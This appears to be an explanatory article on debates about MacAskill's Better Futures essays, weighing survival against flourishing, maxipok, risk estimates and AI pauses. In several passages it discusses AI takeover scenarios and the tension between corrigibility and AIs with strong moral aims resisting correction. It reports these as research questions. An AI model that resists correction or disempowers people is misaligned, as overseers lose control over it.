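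People also disagree about what would count as harm. Another commenter told West that many people would regard a world full of happy digital beings as a flourishing one, even if those beings had disempowered humans. Two people with different views on this could agree on every prediction about digital rights and still disagree about whether to support those rights.

West was replying to a commenter who thought that survival was the less robust goal, because surviving is good only if the future is good. Most wild animals may live bad lives, and people may create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer, especially if they create those minds for their own use. JackM made a similar argument at Tremlett's symposium and concluded that extinction was not obviously terrible. MacAskill doubted that wild animals would matter much to the total. The Sun produces about two billion times as much energy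 as reaches the Earth, so he expected digital beings in the solar system alone to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one. Even if he is right about the numbers, the digital beings may or may not be happy.

MacAskill agreed that promoting flourishing is in principle more robust than promoting survival, and said this was part of why he worked on it. He also conceded West's point that "any particular intervention to promote Flourishing might be very non-robust". These claims are compatible because increasing flourishing is good by definition, but a particular intervention, such as a law on AI rights, might not increase it.

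The same standard applies to survival. Preventing extinction is an outcome, and some ways of pursuing it could make the future worse. For instance, MacAskill thinks that having a single project build superintelligence looks less attractive once one considers flourishing. Such a project might make AI safer, but whoever controlled it might end up controlling the world.

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that the case for survival also depends on predictions about how good the future would be. If humans died out, another species might replace us, and if none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, the region would stay empty only 25% of the time. If the replacements were also as good as we are, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less than it first appears.

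The problem is more serious for AI takeover, because an AI that disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation. Anyone who says that nobody can predict which civilisations will be better has no long-term reason to prefer ours to the AI's. Most people think the AI's would be worse, and MacAskill accepts that they may be right. But he sees no strong reason to accept that judgement as legitimate while rejecting a judgement about American or Chinese dominance. One possible reason is that human societies resemble each other far more than they resemble an AI civilisation. MacAskill replies that futures under human direction could still differ enormously in value.

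Forethought's supplement also gives a numerical example of the idea that a world in need of saving is probably worth less. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2% in a well-run world, while F is 1% and the risk is 38% in a badly run one. If someone averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the expected value of F is 1.9% rather than 10%. A commenter on the announcement objected that danger and value can have a common cause. Competition increases the risk from AI, but it has also driven much of human progress, so a dangerous world might have better prospects than a safe one under a single ruler.

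Tyler John concluded from such cases that anyone who thinks preventing extinction has great long-term value must have some view of what the survivors will do, and that people may be able to change some of what that view depends on. Manheim replied that someone could care about extinction without being a longtermist or a utilitarian, for example because they care about the next two or three centuries. This is a good reason to prevent extinction, and it needs no forecast about distant galaxies, but it doesn't explain why a longtermist should trust predictions about survival and dismiss all predictions about flourishing. West's point is most convincing for something like an engineered pandemic, which almost everyone wants to prevent. It is less convincing for an AI takeover, where the long-term case depends on comparing one civilisation with another.

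### Proposals and early versions

MacAskill expects many of the proposals in Forethought's list to turn out to be misguided or even harmful. Several would keep options open. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier and require AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. New space laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Major new laws and institutions could expire unless legislators renewed them. His precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones started five years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States.

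These measures answer part of Manheim's objection, because someone who can't tell which future is best still has reason to avoid closing off the choice. But they also carry risks. For example, giving a single country or coalition a large lead could slow a sudden acceleration in AI progress, because the leader could pause without being overtaken. MacAskill warns that this could also leave one extremely powerful entity in charge.

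Other proposals would steer the future more directly. People could develop AI systems that check facts, make forecasts or advise politicians. An independent agency could rate models on how well they help users form correct beliefs. Institutions could adopt better voting methods. Researchers could work out what political and economic rights AIs should have, not only whether they can suffer.

Many of these problems concern technology that doesn't exist yet. MacAskill and Trammell therefore recommend working on "baby" versions of them, as AI safety researchers did when they developed tools on existing models in the hope that the tools would later work on superintelligent ones. They give three examples:

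- **AI values.** Developers already have to decide what goals and values their systems should have. The answers could affect the advice that future leaders receive, and they could affect what an AI would do if it took over.
- **Public reasoning.** MacAskill and Trammell think that current worries about AI distorting public debate are often overblown. They expect the problem to become much more serious as AI grows more powerful, because people might fix their existing beliefs in place or adopt false but very persuasive ideas.
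- **Asteroid mining.** Governments will soon have to decide who may own material from asteroids, and their decisions could set precedents for other star systems.

Early versions provide some of the feedback that Manheim found missing. A researcher can test whether a model gives honest advice, or whether a forecasting tool improves decisions. Nobody can similarly test whether a rule about asteroids will influence the ownership of galaxies. MacAskill and Trammell admit that issues like deep space governance arise late, so there will be far more AI labour to work on them and early efforts are more likely to be irrelevant. They accept that this often calls for a major discount, but argue that the expected value can still be very high even after a 90% reduction.

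Work on AI values could influence the future more directly, but it may conflict with a common goal of AI safety research. MacAskill would like AI systems to be uncertain about morality and to care about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. AI safety researchers often aim instead for corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI with strong moral aims of its own may be less likely to accept correction, and MacAskill says this trade-off could be real and major.

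Forethought continued this work in 2026. Its staff page for MacAskill, *William MacAskill*, lists articles from March on the importance of AI character, whether AI should sometimes be proactively prosocial, and concrete projects to prepare for AGI. In April, the EA Forum promoted the Better Futures essays for a week (Tremlett, *Better Futures Highlight Week*, 2026), and Moorhouse answered readers' questions. He said that Forethought was running a research programme on space, but he did not currently think space governance should be effective altruism's next big cause. He agreed with a reader that binding international treaties could not be expected to hold, and thought other policies might matter more.

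In *jordanstone's quick takes*, the forum user jordanstone has also sought people to help set up a separate organisation for research on space governance. It would work with specialists in space law and policy and talk to companies and governments. So the research is attracting people and becoming more specific, but it is still a long way from changing a law or treaty, and most of it comes from Forethought.

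### Aiming for the best or improving the likely

During the April discussion, a reader named Rafael asked why anyone should aim at a near-best future if, by the essays' own account, we will probably miss it. He compared society to a ship on an uncharted sea, and said that improving the ship so that it reliably reached better waters might do more good than steering for one small island.

Moorhouse separated two worries. The first is that a plan that maximises the chance of a great future might have a lower expected value than a more modest plan, for instance if it meant handing all power to one group and hoping for the best. He found this fairly plausible. He said the essays propose only a rule of thumb, to favour actions that make great futures more likely, and that this rule is useful only if it usually picks out the actions with the highest expected value. The second worry is that a long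 shot at a great future might have the highest expected value and still be wrong to take. Moorhouse was sympathetic to that too, and said the essays do not claim that the right action always maximises expected value.

How well the rule works depends on how value is spread across possible futures. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future worth 1 and a 90% chance of one worth 0.01. Making the likelier future 50% better would add only 0.45 percentage points to F, about as much as raising the chance of the best future from 10% to 10.45%. If the likelier future were worth 0.2 instead, the same 50% improvement would add 9 points. MacAskill lists the shape of this distribution as an open research question.

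MacAskill's own goal, which he calls viatopia, is less specific than Rafael's island. It is a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Moorhouse likewise hoped that aiming for great futures and improving likely ones would recommend similar actions in practice. He gave the example of preventing the concentration of power, which both approaches seem to support. Rafael replied by citing the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

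Concentrated power may be such a case. In the toy model of five multiplied factors, if one decision-maker got all five equally right or equally wrong, the average would rise from about 0.03 to about 0.17 without any single factor improving. MacAskill notes this effect but also warns that the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. In the comments on Forethought's announcement, he said he leaned towards decentralisation but felt "really torn".

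## Does survival have to come first?

Nobody can flourish after extinction, but that doesn't mean work on survival should come first. The SF model multiplies S by F, so both are necessary. In the main example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so one more percentage point of S adds 0.001 to the expected value of the future, while one more point of F adds 0.008.

Raising either factor also makes gains in the other more valuable. If F rose from 10% to 20%, each percentage point of S would be worth twice as much. People who work to prevent extinction for the sake of the long-run future therefore have a reason to want work on flourishing to succeed.

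A better argument for putting survival first is about timing. Extinction ends every other project for good, but a civilisation that survives can work on flourishing later, when it knows more and has better tools.

### Maxipok and the long reflection

Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that utilitarians who care about total wellbeing should make minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* presents the same idea in stages, which the EA Forum post *What is existential security?* summarises. Humanity first reaches existential security, a lasting state of very low existential risk. It then undertakes a "long reflection" on what is worth achieving, and only afterwards tries to achieve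 it. MacAskill himself described a similar first stage in a 2018 interview.

This argument for deferral is partly a claim about F, which is an average over everything survivors might do, including their own efforts to improve the future. Someone confident that survivors will put things right should set F near 100%, and the model will then favour survival without any rule about timing. Accepting an F of 10% means accepting that survivors will probably fall far short even with those efforts.

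The same effort on flourishing might achieve more if people made it later. But MacAskill expects some opportunities to close soon after AGI makes permanent institutions possible, so a plan to leave flourishing to later generations has to include some work now to keep their options open.

### The case against maxipok

MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the resources. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The gain from the action is then:

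(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the good the action does by changing the risk of catastrophe. The second, which maxipok leaves out, is the good it does by changing how well things go if there is no catastrophe.

In their example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering creating a strong world government. This would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If K_b is 1, the lower risk adds 0.01 in value and the worse future subtracts 0.05, so the world is better off without the world government. Following maxipok would still mean creating it. If the extinction risk were above 5%, the same government would be worth having.

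Maxipok would still be a good guide if almost every likely future were either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom gave it some support by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time.

One reason to expect this is that our descendants may be very rich. People benefit less and less from each extra unit they spend on themselves, but they may value each extra unit spent on moral goals about as much as the last. Even a weak wish to do good might therefore lead our descendants to devote nearly all their additional resources to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires, such as the desire to live as long as possible, also have no natural limit. They add that people's moral goals could be mistaken.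 For example, people might fill the cosmos with temples to their favoured god.

Dichotomy could also hold if the best uses of resources were more than a thousand times as valuable as other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences may far exceed the rest. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests the opposite.

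Even if the best uses are that much better, different groups could divide up space. If one group controlled 30% of all resources and used them in the best way, the future would have about 30% of its potential value. Raising that share to 31% would do a great deal of good without averting any catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the EA Forum version of the argument, replied that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, and nobody could easily change the total.

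Other commenters defended maxipok as a heuristic. One said that a rule of thumb cannot be "false", and that showing that a better action sometimes exists doesn't give people a better rule for finding it. The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and so count as existential catastrophes. That may well be right, but it wouldn't put survival first in the Better Futures essays' sense. The essays count only futures within 0.1 percentage points of zero as failures to survive, so preventing a lock-in at 5% of the best feasible value is work on F.

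Another commenter thought maxipok was easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. This is a practical reason to begin with survival, and it doesn't depend on Dichotomy.

Some people defend maxipok by claiming that only extinction has permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this claim supports a narrower rule of maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. That rule gives no reason to work on AI alignment, because a civilisation built by AIs that had killed everyone would still have originated with humans.

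### How likely is survival?

In Forethought's announcement, MacAskill cites three estimates of risk this century. The forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction at about 4%, and a survey of superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, put it at 1%. Ord put total existential risk at 16%. The first two estimates leave out a valueless AI takeover that spares human lives, so they understate the risk of non-survival.

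One reader complained that the evidence was dated (Ord's estimate came from 2020 and the superforecasters' from 2022) and that prediction markets are poorly suited to such questions. A commenter who works on alignment thought that a close look at the problem ruled out any estimate below 10%, and that people became more pessimistic the longer they studied it. Another commenter replied that this could be a selection effect, because worried people enter the field and people who reject the arguments have little reason to publicise their views.

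At Tremlett's symposium in March 2025, Greg Colbourn put the chance that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out the biosphere this century much higher, at about 90%, unless a global moratorium prevented it. A professional forecaster who commented on the announcement knew people at the UK government's AI Security Institute who put the risk of extinction far above 10%.

MacAskill doubts that the risk to survival is extremely high, because most people badly want to live. For it to be that high, he argues, those in charge of superintelligent AI would have to be deluded about the danger or willing to gamble their lives for more power. A commenter answered that one developer holding back doesn't stop the others, so a single overconfident leading company might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

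But his main argument doesn't depend on survival being likely. When he wrote that we may be closer to the "ceiling" on survival than on flourishing, he meant that S is larger than F, even if S is far from 100%. If F is 10%, flourishing is the larger problem whenever the risk of non-survival is below 90%. He accepts that the argument weakens as that risk rises, and according to the announcement, it does not hold for readers with a very high "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe.

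The table uses the SF model's formula to show how much larger the problem of non-flourishing is than that of non-survival at different levels of risk.

| Risk of non-survival | Scale ratio if F = 50% | Scale ratio if F = 10% | Scale ratio if F = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5.3 | 47 | 520 |
| 20% | 4 | 36 | 396 |
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 2.3 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 11 |

If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, as MacAskill and Trammell believe, which goal should take priority depends only on the scale ratio. At a 50% risk, flourishing is then well ahead for someone who puts F at 10%, but only level with survival for someone who puts F at 50%.

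### Near-certain doom

Colbourn also put the chance of superintelligence within five years above 70%, and the chance of death if it arrives at about 90%. He argued that if extinction is likely and near, there is probably no time for work on civilisation's long-run course to produce results. He added that the best possible future would require an aligned superintelligence, and that nobody had shown that aligning one was possible even in theory.

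Lack of time also counts against slow work on survival, including alignment research that needs a decade to pay off. It favours the fastest option, which Colbourn thinks is a moratorium. His second point is that the best futures require alignment, but if alignment is impossible, more research on it won't help either.

Tyler John saw "a large minority chance" that people would align superintelligence this century. He also offered an argument for working on other things, which is that extra work on alignment matters only if the problem is neither easy enough to be solved without it nor hopeless. Nobody knows how likely it is that alignment falls between those extremes, and the same argument applies to work on flourishing.

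In a separate toy model, John tried to show that flourishing could take priority even at a 90% risk of extinction. He assigned the default future a value of 1 if we survive and the best attainable future a value of 1,000. The current expected value is then 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it tenfold, to 1, while ensuring that survivors reached the best future would raise it a thousandfold, to 0.1 × 1,000, or 100.

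John gave the second multiplier as 100 instead of 1,000, and concluded that reducing extinction risk should get the resources only if it was ten times more tractable. The correct threshold is about 100 times (or 111, if one compares the gains of 99.9 and 0.9), so he understated his own case. Colbourn replied that reducing extinction risk did meet the tenfold threshold because aligning superintelligence is difficult, but he would need a much larger difference in tractability to meet the corrected one.

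Colbourn also asked why preventing extinction now would mean losing the thousandfold potential forever. John admitted that the number was arbitrary. He said that if the default future is only a thousandth as good as the best one, our descendants are evidently not very good at improving the future, so we can't leave the job to them. That follows from his assumption, but anyone who thinks we can leave it to them will reject the assumption.

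In practice, John spends more of his own resources on extinction risk than on flourishing, partly because he does not want to die in his thirties.

### Timelines and a pause

MacAskill and Trammell admit in Forethought's August 2025 supplement that there may not be enough time for work on flourishing. AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop as fields, and superintelligence might arrive before newer fields can do the same. Work in the most neglected areas therefore looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. MacAskill has also told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, so he can't be confident there will be enough time.

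A pause in AI development could give both kinds of work more time. During the EA Forum's Better Futures week in April 2026, a reader was surprised that MacAskill wanted a pause only after AI had reached human level. The reader argued that many chances to improve the future come early in the transition to advanced AI, and that the world permanently loses them if it doesn't pause at once. For example, people could use the time to make the first human-level AIs competent moral advisers rather than systems that flatter their users.

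Another participant preferred an international pause in two years to one now, because AI would by then be able to help with these problems. That might make the pause ten times as useful, whereas a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. The participant thought the world could manage only a limited amount of pausing, but was tentative about all of this.

The reader asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent and build the institutions for a later one, though the other participant worried that it could do the opposite if people saw no results. The reader also doubted that later AIs would help as much with ethics as with mathematics, because developers train AI on large amounts of data and quick feedback, and philosophy provides little of either. The other participant replied that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because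 science has to wait for experiments and philosophy needs only thought.

The deferral argument depends on this disagreement too. It assumes that survivors will have better tools for deciding what to do with the future. If AI becomes very good at engineering and persuasion before it becomes good at moral reasoning, survivors may have to make permanent decisions without those tools.

### Existential security

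Several commenters on the announcement objected that getting through this century isn't enough. A civilisation that escapes one catastrophe but remains exposed to the next will still lose almost all of its future. In Ord's example, with a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last only about another 100 centuries on average. If the risk began at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

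MacAskill replied that long-run risk reduces the value of gains in S and F by the same proportion. If there is only a 50% chance of surviving later centuries, a percentage point of S adds 0.0005 to expected value instead of 0.001, and a percentage point of F adds 0.004 instead of 0.008, so a point of F is still worth eight times as much.

This addresses the comparison between S and F, but reducing long-run risk might be better than improving either. In the same example, eliminating this century's risk would raise the value of the future by a quarter, eliminating risk in later centuries would double it, and solving non-flourishing would multiply it by ten. But if the chance of surviving later centuries were only 1%, long-run risk would be the largest problem of the three, because eliminating it would multiply the value by 100.

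MacAskill thinks the chance is much higher than that. He cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that a surviving civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a very safe state within a few centuries. Cheap detection and sterilisation would stop pathogens, space settlements would survive local disasters, and AI police could enforce treaties for billions of years.

MacAskill expects ways of reducing long-run risk to resemble work on flourishing, such as making human decisions wiser, but a commenter gave space settlement as a counterexample. If each of n settlements independently had a probability p of perishing, the probability of losing all of them would be pⁿ, which quickly becomes tiny as n grows, even if human decisions become no wiser. However, the risks might not be independent, since a hostile AI could pursue people to every settlement.

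Achieving security could also reduce flourishing. One commenter noted that a mass surveillance regime might make humanity secure and still be bad to live under. Shulman's AI police could likewise make a bad regime permanent. If humanity became secure in that way before the long reflection, it might no longer be able to act on what it concluded.

### Which world gets saved

Trammell asked in 2018 which world gets saved when someone prevents a catastrophe. In the supplement's example of well-run and badly run worlds, expected F falls from 10% to 1.9% once we learn that the world needed rescuing, because a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run.

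On these figures, removing all risk of non-survival would add only 0.38 percentage points to the value of the future, compared with 2 points if S and F were unrelated. The scale ratio would rise from 36 to about 185. But this assumes that efforts to prevent catastrophes reduce the risk in each world in proportion to how high it is there. A measure that cut the risk by one percentage point in both worlds would be worth as much as in the original model.

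One commenter on the announcement doubted that danger and value were so closely related, because much of the risk depends on how hard alignment is and whether AI progress suddenly accelerates, and neither seems to have much bearing on how good a surviving civilisation would be. MacAskill answered that if extra effort saves a world, alignment there was not impossibly hard. People in that world could have prevented the catastrophe but would not have done so without the extra effort, and he thinks such a world is probably in a bad state generally. His answer is more convincing if the danger came from negligence than if the problem was difficult and the extra effort happened to solve it.

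MacAskill and Trammell offer a counterexample of their own. If AI can in principle get far more out of each unit of computation than it does now, dangerous systems may arrive faster, but a good civilisation could also create more value with the same resources. In that case, a world that needed saving from AI would be worth more than average. They think the argument for a discount is stronger, but call this debatable.

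MacAskill also answered the objection that competition drives both danger and progress. He agreed that this was true historically, with some reservations about how today's societies treat animals, but doubted that it would hold in a world with AGI. Liberal societies have done well partly because they are good at science and economic growth, and he expects those strengths to stop setting societies apart. He called the "which world gets saved" point a bit of a "throwaway argument" in the series, though potentially important, and said he would love more discussion of it.
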